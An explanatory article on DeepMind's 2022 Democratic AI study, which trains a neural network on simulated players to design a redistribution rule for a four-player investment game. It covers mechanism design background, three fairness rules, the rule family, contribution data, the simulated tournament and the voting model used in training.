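# Democratic AI: training a neural network to design a redistribution rule that people vote for

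## The sharing problem, the investment game and the study in outline

Democratic AI is a method that uses machine learning to look for social and economic rules that a majority of people will vote for. Researchers at DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company in London, developed it with academics from Exeter, Oxford and University College London. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) described it in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in July 2022. They studied how a group should share the proceeds of a joint investment. They trained a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, to divide the money, and the only measure of success in training was how many votes its division won. People then played for real money under the network's rule and under a rival rule, and the network's rule won a majority of the votes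 in every such comparison. The game was small, and Oliver Hauser, an Exeter economist and co-author, called the approach "only a prototype" in the University of Exeter's *‘Democratic AI’ makes more favoured economic policy decisions* (2022).

### Mechanism design

The study belongs to a branch of economics called mechanism design, which works out the rules of a game so that players who look after their own interests bring about an outcome that the designer wants. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) awarded that year's economics prize to Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson for laying its foundations, and credited the theory with helping economists to find efficient trading mechanisms, regulation schemes and voting procedures. Maskin (2007) explained in his prize lecture, *Mechanism Design*, that most economic theory tries to predict the outcomes of existing institutions,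 while a mechanism designer starts with a goal and looks for an institution that would reach it. The designer usually lacks information that the participants have, and they may have reasons to misreport it.

In Maskin's example, an energy authority chooses one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob, and wants one that both rank first or second. That fuel is either oil or gas, depending on how much the two care about the future, and only Alice and Bob know which case holds. Asking them does not work, because Alice prefers gas to oil in both cases and will always report the case that favours gas, while Bob prefers oil in both and will always report the other. The authority would have to toss a coin and would be right half the time. Maskin instead has Alice choose a row and Bob a column in a small table with a fuel in each of its four cells. He arranges the fuels so that their self-interested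 choices lead to oil when oil is best and gas when gas is best, even though the authority never learns which case holds.

The example works because the authority has a definite goal and because Alice and Bob act predictably on their rankings. Both conditions are hard to find outside textbooks. The companion paper *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), which shares seven authors with Democratic AI, makes a similar point: mechanism design methods rely on strong assumptions about how participants behave, such as rationality, or about what the designer knows beforehand. Democratic AI replaces the designer's chosen goal with participants' votes, and the assumption of rationality with a model of how people were observed to play.

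### Why sharing is a hard case

When several people pool their money and the investment pays off, an equal split looks unfair to whoever put in the most. Paying each person in proportion to the sum invested addresses this but ignores how much each had to start with. In the summary that DeepMind published alongside the paper, Koster and colleagues ask whether two people who contribute the same amount should receive the same share when one gave everything and the other only a fraction. The study uses three fairness rules, each of which political philosophers have defended: strict egalitarian (equal shares), libertarian (shares in proportion to the sum contributed) and liberal egalitarian (shares in proportion to the fraction contributed of what each person had).

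When people can see how the last pot was divided, they take that into account in deciding how much to put into the next one. The choice of rule therefore affects the size of the pot as well as how fairly it is shared. A rule that pays the same to people who contribute and people who contribute nothing may leave nothing to share, and a rule that takes too much from the richest member may lose the largest contribution. The designer has to consider how a rule will change what people contribute.

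### Public goods and free riding

Economists study this tension with the public goods game. Each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to keep and how much to pay into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by some factor and divides it equally among all members, including those who paid nothing. A free rider is a member who takes a share without contributing.

*The Free Rider Problem* (Garrett Cullity, 2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions under which the temptation to free ride arises: a member's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, the member's own contribution costs more than it brings back to that member, and it has little effect on what the others do. Each member can then reason that their own contribution won't determine whether the good is provided. If enough members reason this way, all may end up worse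 off than if everyone had contributed.

In the game, the second condition depends on the marginal per capita return, which is how much of each contributed coin comes back to the contributor. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) defines it as the multiplier divided by the size of the group. If the multiplier were larger than the number of players, contributors would get back more than a coin for each coin, and even a selfish player would contribute. If it were below 1, the pot would pay out less than the players put in, and nobody should contribute. The dilemma exists when the multiplier is between 1 and the number of players, a condition that *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* also states for games with unequal players.

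Real players contribute some of what they have, although pure self-interest predicts that they would contribute nothing. *Aging and wisdom*, a 2015 review, cites a meta-analysis of 27 studies with 711 groups in which players contributed an average of 37.7 per cent of what they had. A designer who expects people to give nothing, or everything, will be wrong about most groups, which is one of the main reasons to learn from recorded play.

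### The investment game

Koster and colleagues built their investment game on the public goods game and changed two things: players may start with different amounts, and the division of the pot need not be equal. Four players play ten rounds together. At the start of every round player *i* receives an endowment of *e*ᵢ coins and privately splits it, in whole coins, between a "project" and a "private account". Coins in the private account stay with the player and do not grow. The four contributions, *c*₁ to *c*₄, go into the project, where the computer multiplies their sum by 1.6, and the result is the public fund. A redistribution rule (the study's word is "mechanism") then decides what fraction of the fund each player receives. With *y*ᵢ for the player's payout, earnings in the round are

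*e*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ + *y*ᵢ.

The fractions always add up to one, so no rule can create or destroy coins. The group's total earnings under any rule are therefore its total endowments plus 0.6 coins for every coin contributed. A rule can make the group richer only by getting people to contribute more.

Each contributed coin becomes 1.6 coins, and under equal sharing each of the four players receives 0.4 of a coin. The contributor therefore loses 0.6 of a coin, while the other three players gain 1.2 between them. If every player has 10 coins and all four contribute everything, the project holds 40 coins, the fund is 64 and everybody earns 16. If one player holds back, the other three put in 30 and the fund is 48. The three contributors then earn 12 each, and the free rider, who kept 10 coins, earns 22. The group's total earnings fall from 64 to 58, while the free rider earns 6 more than if everyone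 had contributed. If all four hold back, they earn 10 each.

Each coin put into the project costs its owner 0.6 of a coin, whatever the others do. Playing ten rounds gives strictly self-interested players no reason to contribute if they expect the others to be self-interested too. Nobody has a reason to give in the tenth round, since there are no later rounds to influence. The ninth then becomes in effect the last, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. The parameters are not unusual. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, a German study from 2014, also used groups of four and a multiplier of 1.6.

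### Five endowment conditions

One player in each group, the head player, always receives 10 coins a round. The other three, the tail players, each receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins, depending on which of five endowment conditions the group is in. When the tail players also receive 10, the head player has no advantage. The computer assigned conditions and roles at random, and players kept the same endowment for the whole session. Nobody earned the larger endowment, and people might well vote differently about wealth that someone had earned.

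Koster and colleagues measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and rises towards 1 as one person comes to hold everything. One way to compute it is to add up the absolute differences between all ordered pairs of people and divide the sum by twice the mean times the square of the number of people. In the condition (10, 2, 2, 2), the head player differs from each of the three tail players by 8 coins. Counting each pair in both directions gives 6 × 8 = 48. The mean endowment is 4, so the divisor is 2 × 4 × 16 = 128, and 48/128 = 0.375. Koster and colleagues round this to 0.38 and compare it with inequality in present-day Russia. The comparison is loose, because the coefficient cannot exceed 0.75 in a group of four.

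The same calculation gives the figures for the other conditions. The last column of the table shows what each player would earn in a round if all four contributed everything and shared the fund equally.

| Endowments | Coins per round | Gini coefficient | Earnings of each player, full contribution and equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 2, 2) | 16 | 0.375 | 6.4 |
| (10, 4, 4, 4) | 22 | 0.205 | 8.8 |
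| (10, 6, 6, 6) | 28 | 0.107 | 11.2 |
| (10, 8, 8, 8) | 34 | 0.044 | 13.6 |
| (10, 10, 10, 10) | 40 | 0 | 16.0 |

In the first two conditions, the head player earns less when everyone contributes everything and the fund is shared equally than when nobody contributes, so the usual result of the public goods game, that everyone gains if everyone contributes, doesn't hold for that player. In (10, 2, 2, 2), the head player holds 10 of the group's 16 coins. If the head player keeps them all and the tail players contribute their 6, the fund is 9.6 coins and each player's equal share is 2.4. The head player ends up with 12.4 coins and each tail player with 2.4, only 0.4 more than they started with. A rule for unequal groups therefore has to give the head player some reason to contribute, and it also has to win votes in a group where three of the four voters are tail players.

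### The players and the session

The researchers recruited players over about eight months from two crowd-work websites, advertising to users in the United Kingdom and the United States. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the study, identifies the websites as Prolific Academic and Amazon Mechanical Turk and describes the screens that players saw. A session took 20 to 30 minutes and paid up to £8, made up of a base payment and a bonus that grew with the coins earned. Coins were worth more pounds in groups with small endowments, so that the stakes were on average the same across groups.

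The four players in each group played together in real time. They had two minutes for each screen, and the computer replaced anyone who ran out of time twice with a program that responded at random. The researchers excluded games with missing data from their main analyses. They used exclusion lists to keep out repeat players but collected no identifiers, and they acknowledge that they cannot be certain every participant was a different person.

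A session in Experiments 1 to 3 had 34 rounds in four blocks:

1. Ten tutorial rounds with equal sharing.
2. Ten rounds under one redistribution rule.
3. Ten rounds under a rival rule, after which each player voted for one of the two.
4. Four further rounds under one of the two rules, with the votes setting the odds of which it would be.

Players learned at the end of the first block that they would vote. In the second and third blocks, the rules appeared as "referee A" and "referee B", each with its own colour and symbol. Nobody explained either rule or told players where it came from. They had to work out what each referee rewarded by looking at the results screen, which showed what all four players had contributed and received after each round. In the preprint's example, one player puts in 6 coins and another 4, the 10 coins become 16, and an equal split gives everyone 4, including the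 two who contributed nothing.

The screens in the second and third blocks showed this equal split first, as the "original" earnings, with the referee's division beside it. After ten rounds of practice with equal sharing, players therefore saw every rule as a correction to it, which could have influenced their votes. Koster and colleagues chose this design partly to show players how a social dilemma can arise. They also ran control sessions with a block of libertarian sharing after the tutorial. They report, without giving figures, that play hardly changed in the conditions they checked and that people still preferred the network's rule.

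### The pipeline and the four experiments

The network learned its rule by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its settings to make higher-scoring actions more likely. Nobody shows it a correct answer. Here the action was a division of the public fund and the score was the number of votes that followed, so the researchers did not have to define a fair division in advance.

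This kind of learning takes an enormous number of games, and playing them with paid volunteers would have been too slow and expensive. Koster and colleagues therefore worked in four steps. First, they collected records of people playing the game. Second, they trained other neural networks on these records to imitate how people contribute, and gave these virtual players a voting formula fitted to real votes. Third, they trained the network that designs the rule, the designer network, on games among virtual players. Fourth, they tested the resulting rule against rival rules with new groups of real people, and fed the new records back into the first step. The rule that came out of these rounds of refinement is called the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism, or HCRM.

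The weakness of this design is that a network that wins the votes of simulated players may have learned only their quirks. The last step guards against this by testing the network on new people, and the study's evidence comes from that test.

The study reports four experiments. Experiment 1, with 756 players, measured how much people contribute under each of the three fairness rules. Experiment 2, with 2,508 players by the paper's count, compared HCRM with each of those rules in all five endowment conditions. Experiment 3, with 736 players, compared HCRM with the rational mechanism (RM), which was trained the same way except that the simulated players pursued their own earnings instead of imitating people. In Experiment 4, 244 players chose between HCRM and a human referee. The referees were 61 former players whom the researchers had trained for up to an hour and paid £2 for each vote won.

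The paper gives a total of 4,776 people for the first three experiments, but the three figures above add up to 4,000. The missing 776 equals the number of ballots in the contest between HCRM and the strict egalitarian rule, so the count for Experiment 2 most likely leaves that group out. The researchers trained the virtual players on about 4,000 more sets of records, some incomplete, from pilot sessions.

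## Three principles for sharing, and the rules that lie between them

A redistribution rule for the investment game turns four endowments and four contributions into four payouts. Koster and colleagues write each of their three fairness rules as a short formula and link each to a philosopher.

Let *C* stand for the sum of the four contributions, so that the public fund is 1.6 × *C*. The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone a quarter of it:

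*y*ᵢ = 1.6 × *C* / 4.

Koster and colleagues cite Kai Nielsen for this rule, whose 1979 article *Radical Egalitarian Justice* equates justice with equality.

The libertarian rule returns to each player what that player's own coins have grown into:

*y*ᵢ = 1.6 × *c*ᵢ.

This principle is associated with the philosopher Robert Nozick, author of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nobody's payout depends on what anyone else does, so the group project in effect becomes four private investments, each growing by 60 per cent.

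The liberal egalitarian rule, which the study links to Ronald Dworkin's *Sovereign Virtue*, starts from relative contributions. Write ρᵢ = *c*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ for the fraction of the endowment that player *i* puts in, and *P* for the sum of the four fractions. Then

*y*ᵢ = 1.6 × *C* × ρᵢ / *P*.

The idea is that people should be held responsible for their choices but not for the advantages they started with. In the game, chance sets a player's endowment, and the player chooses what fraction of it to contribute. A tail player who contributes 2 coins out of 2 therefore receives the same payout as a head player who contributes 10 out of 10.

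Economists had already used these three principles in experiments. Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2005), in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, separate two reasons why one person may produce more than another: effort, which people control, and talent, which they don't. Strict egalitarians hold people responsible for neither, libertarians for both, and liberal egalitarians for effort alone. The experiment gave 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each to invest. Chance decided whether a student's investments doubled or quadrupled, and pairs of students then proposed how to divide what the two had produced. On average they claimed almost all of their own production and about two thirds of their partner's. They also seemed to take more from a partner whose money came from a high rate of return than from one who had invested a lot, as one would expect if at least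 some of them cared about the difference between luck and effort. In the investment game, by contrast, every coin grows at the same rate, and chance decides how many coins a player has to invest.

### One round under the three rules

Suppose a group has endowments (10, 4, 4, 4), and the head player contributes 5 coins while each tail player contributes all 4. The contributions total 17 coins and the fund is 27.2. The relative contributions are 0.5 for the head player and 1 for each tail player, which sum to 3.5, so under the liberal egalitarian rule the head player receives one seventh of the fund and each tail player two sevenths. The table gives the payouts and each player's earnings, which include the coins kept in the private account.

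| Rule | Payout to head | Payout to each tail | Earnings of head | Earnings of each tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 7.8 |

The group earns 32.2 coins in every row. The head player contributed the most, 5 coins, and gets back the least under the liberal egalitarian rule, 3.9 coins. The tail players do best under that rule and worst under the libertarian one. If these contributions were fixed and everyone voted for their own earnings, the liberal egalitarian rule would win by three votes to one, with the tail players in the majority.

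But contributions aren't fixed, and the three rules give players different reasons to contribute. A player who contributes a coin gets back 0.4 of a coin under equal sharing and 1.6 coins under the libertarian rule. Balaguer and colleagues work out that if players care only about their own earnings, equal sharing has a single Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own), in which no one contributes anything. The libertarian rule, which pays players in proportion to their contributions, gives the same players a reason to contribute everything.

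Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the return on a coin depends on who contributes it. In the round above, a tail player's fourth coin raises their payout by 1.86 coins, more than the libertarian rule would return. The head player's fifth coin raises their payout by only 0.87 coins, so the head player loses by contributing it. One coin is a quarter of a tail player's endowment but a tenth of the head player's, so it raises the tail player's relative contribution more.

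The head player can do better by holding back altogether. Suppose the tail players give everything and the head player gives *c* coins. The head player then earns

10 − *c* + 1.6 × *c* × (12 + *c*) / (30 + *c*).

This comes to 10 coins for giving nothing, 8.9 for giving 5, 8.7 for giving 8 and 8.8 for giving all 10. A head player who wants to earn as much as possible therefore keeps the whole endowment. The fund is then 19.2 coins and each tail player receives 6.4, so the rule that looks most generous to the tail players gives them no more here than the libertarian rule, the least generous one. If the head player had put in everything, all four would have earned 8.8.

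How strongly this applies depends on the tail players' endowment. If everybody contributes everything, all relative contributions equal 1, the rule divides the fund equally, and the head player earns 4 + 1.2 × *t*, where *t* is the endowment of each tail player. This exceeds the 10 coins the head player would keep by giving nothing only if *t* is above 5. Each further coin the head player contributes brings back at least as much as the one before, so if any coin is worth giving, all the later ones are too, and amounts in between are never best. As long as the tail players give everything, a self-interested head player therefore contributes everything in the conditions (10, 6, 6, 6), (10, 8, 8, 8) and (10, 10, 10, 10), and nothing in (10, 4, 4, 4) and (10, 2, 2, 2).

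Balaguer and colleagues point out that even if all players only want to earn as much as possible, the designer still has to know how quickly and how well they learn which choices earn more.

### The rules in between

The three rules are points in a larger space of rules, which Koster and colleagues define with two numbers between 0 and 1, *v* and *w*. The number *w* sets how much a player's payout depends on that player's own contribution versus the average contribution of the other three. The number *v* sets the balance between counting contributions as fractions of endowments and counting them in coins.

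With *c*₋ᵢ for the average contribution of the other three players and ρ₋ᵢ for their average relative contribution, the payout has an absolute part,

*y*ᵢ(abs) = 1.6 × [*w* × *c*ᵢ + (1 − *w*) × *c*₋ᵢ],

and a relative part,

*y*ᵢ(rel) = 1.6 × (*C*/*P*) × [*w* × ρᵢ + (1 − *w*) × ρ₋ᵢ],

which *v* combines:

*y*ᵢ = *v* × *y*ᵢ(rel) + (1 − *v*) × *y*ᵢ(abs).

The factor *C*/*P* turns fractions back into coins, so the four payouts add up to the fund for any values of *v* and *w*.

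Setting *w* = 1 and *v* = 0 leaves only 1.6 × *c*ᵢ, the libertarian rule. Setting both to 1 gives the liberal egalitarian rule. Setting *w* = ¼ gives the strict egalitarian rule for every value of *v*. The player's own contribution then gets a quarter of the weight and the average of the other three gets three quarters, so all four contributions count equally and everyone gets the same payout.

Intermediate settings give intermediate payouts. In the worked round, the rule halfway between the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules (*w* = 1, *v* = ½) pays the head player 5.9 coins and each tail player 7.1. When *w* is below ¼, a player's own contribution counts less toward their payout than it does under equal sharing. At *w* = 0 and *v* = 0, a player's payout depends only on what the others gave, so the head player receives 6.4 coins and each tail player 6.9.

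When *v* is 0, each contributed coin returns 1.6 × *w* coins to its owner, so contributing is profitable once *w* is above 0.625, well short of the libertarian end. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish a strong version of strict egalitarianism, which divides everything produced equally, from a weak version, in which people first take back what they invested and then split the profit equally. The weak version corresponds to *v* = 0 and *w* of about 0.72. In the worked round, it would give the head player 7.55 coins and each tail player 6.55. Each contributed coin would return 1.15 coins to its owner, so nobody would gain by free riding. The study's strict egalitarian rule is the strong version, which does have a free-rider problem.

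When all endowments are equal, *v* makes no difference. If everyone has *e* coins, then *P* = *C*/*e*, so the factor *C*/*P* is *e*. Multiplying a relative contribution by *e* gives the contribution in coins, so the relative and absolute parts are equal, and the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules give the same payouts. For example, if four players with 10 coins each contribute 10, 5, 5 and 0, both rules pay them 16, 8, 8 and 0. As the game represents them, Nozick's and Dworkin's positions differ only when some players start with more coins than others.

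Koster and colleagues call the whole space the "ideological manifold". To map it, they took ten values of each number, had simulated players play under each of the 100 resulting rules, and recorded the payouts to head and tail players relative to their endowments. They then used multidimensional scaling to place the rules on a plane, with rules that gave similar payouts close together. Two rules with quite different formulas can therefore be neighbours if players earn about the same under both.

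The limits of this space matter for what the network could later add. With *w* = 1, a player's payout is always proportional to the fraction they contribute, the number of coins they contribute, or a mix of the two. No rule in the family cuts off payouts below a minimum contribution or takes earlier rounds into account.

### What people contributed in Experiment 1

Calculations that assume self-interested players are a poor guide to what people do, so Koster and colleagues measured contributions under all three rules. Experiment 1 had 756 players in 189 groups, with tail endowments of 2, 4 or 10 coins. All groups played ten rounds of equal sharing. The statistics reported in the journal imply that 92 groups then played under the libertarian rule and 97 under the liberal egalitarian rule. Nobody told the players how a rule worked, so changes in their contributions over the ten rounds show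 them learning it.

Under equal sharing, head players contributed less as the rounds went by. The decline was clear with tail endowments of 4 and 10 coins (P < 0.001 in both, where P is the probability of a change at least this large if contributions did not depend on the round). It was weaker, though still significant, with 2 coins (P = 0.023). Economists have seen similar declines in public goods games for decades.

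Under the libertarian rule, head players contributed more over time in all three conditions (P < 0.001 for each). Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players with 2 or 4 coins quickly learned to contribute more (P < 0.001 for each), while the head players' contributions stayed flat (P = 0.139 and P = 0.601). Koster and colleagues point out that this kept the public fund small.

The tail players acted as their incentives would suggest, but the head players did so only in part. With tail endowments of 2 or 4 coins, a head player trying to maximize earnings would have drifted towards giving nothing, and the experiment found no such drift. It may have missed a small one, since the statistics imply only 27 groups in one of these conditions and 34 in the other. Still, a designer who assumed that head players would stop giving entirely would have misjudged these groups.

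The experiment also tested whether inequality changed how much the head player gave. Head players always had 10 coins, so any difference between conditions must come from what the others had. Under equal sharing, there was no significant difference (P = 0.745). Under the liberal egalitarian rule, head players gave less when the others were poorer (P < 0.001), and the endowment condition accounted for 7 per cent of the variation. Under the libertarian rule, the effect reported in the journal was not significant (P = 0.069).

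Self-interest alone would produce this pattern. For each coin contributed, a head player gets back 0.4 under equal sharing and 1.6 under the libertarian rule, however much the others have. The return falls as the tail players get poorer only under the liberal egalitarian rule. Koster and colleagues conclude more broadly that greater inequality dampened productivity, and they relate this to earlier experiments in which unequal endowments affected contributions, especially when players' attention was drawn to the inequality. The journal's figures support that conclusion for one of the three rules.

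In the preprint, by contrast, Koster and colleagues report that head players also gave less to poorer groups under the libertarian rule (P < 0.001). If that is right, self-interest cannot explain why some head players held back coins among poorer companions, since each coin they held back cost them 0.6 of a coin. The journal article does not explain the change.

The journal's later analysis may have mixed data from several rules, which would weaken any effect specific to one of them. The evidence is the reported degrees of freedom, a count that grows with the number of groups compared. For the libertarian test, the preprint gives 91, one less than the 92 groups that played under that rule. The journal gives 280, one less than the total of those 92 groups and the 189 tutorial groups. For the liberal egalitarian test, the journal gives 377, one less than the total for all three rules. The mixing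 is only an inference from these counts, but Koster and colleagues have put the data online, so anyone can rerun the test.

Experiment 1 has other weaknesses, most of which Koster and colleagues acknowledge. The equal-sharing data come from the tutorial block, which always came before the other two rules. Players were still learning the game then, so the fall in contributions may partly reflect people getting used to the screens and to each other. Koster and colleagues also did not balance the order in which groups played the libertarian or liberal egalitarian rule and its rival, an early version of the network's rule. They leave out the data from that early version and report no votes from this experiment. In their defense, they mainly point to Experiment 2, which balanced the order of the rules, gave equal sharing a proper ten-round block, and produced an almost identical pattern of contributions.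 The tutorial is therefore unlikely to explain the differences between the rules.

### The simulated tournament

Before testing any rules on voters, Koster and colleagues wanted to know which rule in the family would be hardest to beat. Trying every pair on real groups would have taken too many people, so they used the virtual players, whose votes follow a formula based on payouts relative to endowments.

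The researchers ran a round-robin tournament, pairing every rule with every other. For each pair, virtual players played ten rounds under each rule, and the formula turned the payouts into votes. The estimates came from 4,096 simulated blocks, according to the preprint. The liberal egalitarian rule won the tournament, with the most votes against all opponents.

The preprint prints the results for nine rules, combining the values 0, ½ and 1 of *v* and *w*. This is the share of the simulated vote that the liberal egalitarian rule won against each of the other eight:

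| | *w* = 0 | *w* = ½ | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v* = 0 | 65.3% | 57.6% | 53.3% (libertarian) |
| *v* = ½ | 65.7% | 57.5% | 50.6% |
| *v* = 1 | 65.4% | 57.9% | the rule itself |

The vote depends mostly on *w*. Rules that tie payouts more closely to a player's own contribution win many more votes, while the choice between counting coins and counting fractions makes a difference only in the last column, and a small one. The liberal egalitarian rule won 50.6 per cent against its nearest rival, the rule halfway to the libertarian one. Figures elsewhere in the table differ by up to 0.4 of a point without any obvious pattern, so a lead of 0.6 would prove little on its own. The other columns give it some support, since the liberal egalitarian rule did at least as well as this rival against every opponent, although two of the nine comparisons were ties to three decimal places.

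The grid doesn't contain the strict egalitarian rule, which would need *w* = ¼. That value lies between two columns in which the liberal egalitarian rule won by about 65 to 35 and 58 to 42, so the strict egalitarian rule would very likely have lost too.

Koster and colleagues describe the liberal egalitarian rule as the tournament's only Nash equilibrium. If two politicians each proposed a rule from the family and cared only about winning votes, both would end up proposing the liberal egalitarian rule, because neither could do better with a different rule, whatever the other proposed.

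A tournament like this may have no such winner. Rule A can beat rule B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. Cycles are a known problem when people divide a sum of money by majority vote, because a new majority can always form around a different split. Koster and colleagues found no cycles. This family of rules makes them less likely, since each rule applies one formula to every player and none can single out a player to pay the others.

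The ranking also rests on simulated voters. Real players never chose between two of the three fairness rules in the four experiments, because every vote included HCRM. Balaguer and colleagues, who reused the liberal egalitarian rule as the opponent in their final test, write that people prefer it to equal sharing. The published votes support this only indirectly, in that HCRM beat the strict egalitarian rule by a wider margin than it beat the liberal egalitarian one.

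The tournament led Koster and colleagues to train the designer network against the liberal egalitarian rule. It also led them to expect that this rule would be the hardest to beat, so they recruited more than twice as many voters for its contest with HCRM as for either of the other two contests.

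## Simulated players: networks that imitate people, and players who maximise earnings

Koster and colleagues needed simulated players because volunteers could not have played enough games. Training adjusted the designer network 10,000 times. Each adjustment used 512 pairs of ten-round games, with one game in each pair played under the network's rule and the other under a rival rule. There were four votes on each pair, or 2,048 votes per adjustment. Real players cast 3,260 votes in the whole of Experiment 2, fewer than two adjustments needed.

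Simulated players decide how much to contribute and how to vote. Virtual players, which imitate people, choose contributions differently from rational players, which try to maximise their own earnings, but both kinds vote by the same formula.

### How a virtual player chooses a contribution

A virtual player is a small neural network that represents one member of a group. After each round it receives 16 numbers, four for each of the four members: endowment, contribution, relative contribution and payout. A real player could read or work out the same information from the results screen. The researchers divided the coin amounts by 10 to put them in about the same range as the relative contributions.

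Take a round of equal sharing with endowments (10, 4, 4, 4), in which the head player gives 5 coins and the tail players give all 4. The network receives 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 for the endowments, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 for the contributions, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1 for the relative contributions, and 0.68 four times for the payouts. It then arrives at the next contribution in four steps:

1. A first layer multiplies the 16 numbers by adjustable weights and adds them up in 64 different ways. A function called tanh squeezes each sum into the range from −1 to 1.
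2. An LSTM (long short-term memory, a network that carries some numbers over from one round to the next) combines the 64 results with what it has kept from earlier rounds. It has 16 units.
3. A last layer turns the output of those units into 11 scores, one for each contribution from 0 to 10 coins.
4. The program masks the scores for contributions larger than the player's endowment and converts the rest into probabilities. A tail player with 4 coins can therefore give 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4.

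The virtual player draws its contribution at random with these probabilities. By the usual count, the network has about 6,500 adjustable settings, which was very small even by 2022 standards.

The memory lets a virtual player treat the same round differently depending on what came before. People may well respond differently to a round that follows five rounds of falling contributions than to an identical round in a group whose contributions are rising. The eleven separate probabilities are useful because people's contributions don't cluster around an average. In the first round most head players gave nothing, half or everything, so a network that predicted a single typical amount would have imitated few of them accurately.

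### The records behind the imitation

During training, the network assigned a probability to each amount a person might contribute next in each recorded round. The penalty was minus the natural logarithm of the probability it had given to the person's actual contribution, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 2.3 for one tenth. Two smaller terms depended on how spread out the predictions were and how large the network's weights were. Training the virtual players took 30,000 updates and less than six hours on ordinary processors.

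The preprint gives the make-up of the training data, 4,809 blocks of ten rounds from pilot sessions:

| Endowments | Blocks |
|---|---|
| Equal | 966 |
| (10, 2, 2, 2) | 322 |
| (10, 4, 4, 4) | 326 |
| (10, 5, 4, 3) | 1,271 |
| (10, 8, 5, 3) | 324 |
| (10, 9, 8, 3) | 300 |
| Drawn at random from 1 to 10 | 1,300 |

Only 648 blocks, about 13 per cent, came from the two most unequal conditions of the later experiments, and the pilots were not designed to test (10, 6, 6, 6) or (10, 8, 8, 8). The groups also played under many different redistribution rules, including early versions of HCRM, so the network was trained on a wider range of rules than the three fairness principles.

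According to the preprint, only 2,491 of the 4,809 blocks had all four players throughout, although Koster and colleagues write that the data included "a handful" of games in which somebody dropped out. In the other 48 per cent of blocks, a program that responded at random replaced at least one player. The researchers excluded the program's moves from the training but kept those of the people who played alongside it, who were partly reacting to its random moves.

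To check the imitation, the researchers collected 288 further blocks from 384 new players, covering all five endowment conditions of the main experiments. They used this set to choose the layer sizes, number of memory units, learning rate and type of penalty, keeping the combination that predicted it best. This is normal practice, but it makes the final network look slightly better on this set than it would on new data. The preprint's evidence for the match is a page of plots comparing virtual and real contributions round by round under four rules. The shapes look alike, but the plots don't include a measure of the remaining difference.

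Training the designer network also required more of the virtual players than this test did. During training, no real contributions corrected the simulation, so a virtual player's mistake in round two affected everyone's choices in round three. The virtual players also had to react to rules that no person had ever played under, as Koster and colleagues acknowledge. This is risky because a network trained to win votes will settle on any rule that virtual players respond to too generously. The pilot data reduced this risk by giving the virtual players records of people playing under early versions of HCRM, which were close to the rules the designer network was producing.

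### How simulated players vote

Write *R*ᴬ for the sum of a player's relative payouts over the ten rounds under rule A, and *R*ᴮ for the same sum under rule B. The probability that the player votes for A is

*p*(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (*R*ᴬ − *R*ᴮ))).

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and 1.4 sets how steeply it rises. If the two sums are equal, the player is equally likely to vote for either rule. A lead of 0.5 for rule A gives it a 67 per cent chance of the vote, a lead of 1 gives it 80 per cent and a lead of 2 gives it 94 per cent. Koster and colleagues report that the designer network learned a similar rule for a wide range of slopes.

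Dividing by the endowment makes a coin count for more with poorer players. One extra coin adds 0.5 to the sum of a player who has 2 coins a round and 0.1 to the sum of a player who has 10. If both players were undecided, the coin raises the chance of a vote to 67 per cent for the poorer player and 53 per cent for the richer one. Moving a coin from an undecided head player to an undecided tail player in (10, 2, 2, 2) therefore gains about 0.13 votes on average, without counting the fact that there are three tail players and one head player.

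The formula also counts only payouts, not the coins a player kept. In (10, 4, 4, 4), if everyone contributes everything under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player receives 8.8 coins and earns 8.8. A head player who keeps the whole endowment and receives nothing back earns 10. Under the formula, a simulated head player who had tried both for ten rounds would almost always vote for the block in which it earned 1.2 fewer coins per round. A rule can therefore win simulated votes by getting players to contribute coins they would have been better off keeping.

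Koster and colleagues chose relative payout because it best predicted votes in their pilot sessions. They later checked this choice against the votes in Experiments 2 and 3 using logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor shifts the odds of an outcome. The factors were the differences between the two blocks in the player's relative payout, the player's payout in coins, and the group's total contributions. Versions with the Gini coefficient or other players' payouts fitted less well. The preprint reports the results as t statistics, each an estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty. Values above about 2 or below about -2 are unlikely to arise by chance.

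| Rival of HCRM | Relative payout | Payout in coins | Group contributions | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.7 | 1.93 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Libertarian | 2.45 | 3.72 | −1.7 | 5.57 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 4.15 | 5.31 | −1.5 | 3.21 |
| RM | 3.41 | 1.29 | 0.16 | 1.81 |

Relative payout is the only factor that is statistically significant against all four rivals, which is the authors' main reason for using it. They also call it the strongest predictor in all four contests, but against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, the payout in coins has the larger t statistic. Both can be true, because a t statistic measures an effect relative to its uncertainty, so a larger effect can have a smaller t statistic if it is estimated less precisely. The two factors are also hard to tell apart, because when endowments are equal, relative payout is a tenth of the payout in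 coins. The table shows that people voted for the rule that paid them more. It gives weaker support to the idea that they judged their payout relative to their endowment, which the formula's tilt towards poorer players depends on.

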